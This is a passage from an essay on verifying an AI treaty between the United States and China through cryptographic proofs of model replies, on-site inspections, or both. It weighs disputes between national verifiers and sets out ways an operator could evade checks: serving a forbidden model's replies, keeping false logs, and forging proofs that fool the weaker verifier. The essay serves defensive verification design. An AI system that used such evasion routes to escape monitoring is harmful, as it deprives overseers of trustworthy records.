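One morning the Chinese verifier accepts all 5,000 proofs from a data centre in Inner Mongolia, while the American verifier rejects three.

| | Proofs alone | Inspectors alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who announces a finding | Each government, from its own software | The head of the inspection team | The head of the team, with a report by cryptographers |
| Who can answer questions | Officials and programmers, if their agencies let them | The inspectors | The inspectors and the cryptographers |
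| What could settle the matter | An agreed reference verifier and fresh proofs | Chip counts, logs and rerun replies | All of these, starting with the three disputed replies |
| What stays uncertain | What else the data centre was doing | The many replies that nobody reran | Hidden data centres and the host's intentions |

If an agreement relied on proofs alone, the American president could announce that China had failed the test while China's foreign ministry said it had passed, and both statements could be accurate. Reporters would have to question officials who were repeating what programmers had told them, and the programmers might work for an agency that does not give interviews.

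But anybody who has the three files and both programs can reproduce this disagreement exactly, which is an advantage over the dispute about the tremor near Lop Nur. If the treaty names a reference verifier, perhaps one written in Lean, specialists can see which national program departed from the agreed rules. If the reference verifier accepts the files, the American program was probably at fault. If it rejects them, China can make new proofs of the same three replies, since its log has fixed what they were, and the dispute over those replies would end if both programs accepted the new proofs.

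If China can't produce the proofs, it will have failed to show compliance, but this won't establish that it cheated, because a damaged log or a faulty chip would have the same effect as a forbidden model. China might also have a good reason to refuse to try again, given the warning that the time taken to make a proof could leak information about the model's weights. Other countries also can't check the proof files without seeing the questions put to the model and its replies, which might include a citizen's medical worries or a ministry's private work.

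Inspectors working alone would avoid this puzzle because they would have no proofs to disagree about. They would visit the data centre, count the chips, compare the logs with the power bills and rerun some replies. But if one reply in a thousand came from a forbidden model and they reran 100, they would have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding any. Because ordinary floating-point arithmetic can produce slightly different results on a rerun, they would also have to decide how much difference to accept as innocent. A government that disliked their judgment might not be convinced, even if the head of the team explained it well.

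Proofs and inspections work better together, partly because whole-number arithmetic suits both. A correctly working computer running the approved whole-number model will give exactly the same tokens every time it is given the same question. Inspectors could therefore load the approved weights on a computer that both sides had examined, enter the three logged questions and print the replies beside the originals. A minister could then check for herself whether the words matched. American and Soviet scientists carried out a similar joint test on a larger scale in 1988, when they measured a nuclear explosion together.

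A match would mean that the approved model does give the logged reply and that the proof failed for a technical reason. A mismatch would be strong evidence that the logged reply came from somewhere else. Inspectors could not do this thousands of times a day, so they would rely on proofs for routine checks and investigate only the exceptions. They would also have to watch for a false log, in which the operator records an approved model's replies but sends users something different. They could catch this by asking questions as ordinary customers and comparing the replies with the log.

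### Verifiers, attackers and signatures

Negotiators could prepare for such a dispute by having each country build its own verifier, much as the warhead passport used both an American and a Russian hash function. The treaty must also state what happens when the two programs disagree. If acceptance by either program is enough, a forger only has to fool the weaker one. If both must accept, a forger has to fool both, but any harmless oddity that makes one program reject an honest proof becomes an incident. At 5,000 proofs a day, a country would submit about 1.8 million a year, so an oddity that affected one honest proof in a million would cause about two false alarms annually. The two laboratories would need time to compare error messages privately before any politician commented.

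A government might also invent a rejection, or alter its verifier to produce one. To prevent this, each side could give the other a hash of its verifier before the treaty took effect and release the verifier if a dispute arose. Everyone could then confirm that it was the same program and run it on the disputed file.

A public attack period would find some faults before the treaty began. Organisers should publish the source code and leave it open after the attack period ends, since in Switzerland people who read the code found critical flaws that thousands of hackers missed. They could offer the largest reward for a file that one national verifier accepts and the other rejects, because such a file would cause a diplomatic crisis if it were discovered after the treaty began. Every change to the software would require another attack period. Organisers should also name the teams that took part,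 since a lack of reported faults would mean little if nobody knew who had looked for them.

A signed expert report would be most useful once a dispute had begun. Cryptographers from both countries and a few others could state in plain words which program had broken the agreed rules and whether new proofs had passed. They would then take questions in public. They should not comment on China's intentions, because they would know no more about those than anyone else.

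Such a panel might well split along national lines, and a leader would then learn little beyond what her own laboratory had told her. But a Chinese cryptographer who signed a finding against the Chinese verifier would be very persuasive, for the same reason that a hawkish senator's support for a treaty is. The rules should let members sign separate statements and require the secretariat to publish everything they sign within a fixed number of days, so that neither government could suppress it.

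The two countries could try much of this without signing a treaty or exposing any secrets. Sable's published tests used Qwen models, which come from the Chinese company Alibaba and have public weights. An American and a Chinese laboratory could each write a verifier for proofs about one of these models, exchange a million files and count how often the verifiers disagreed.
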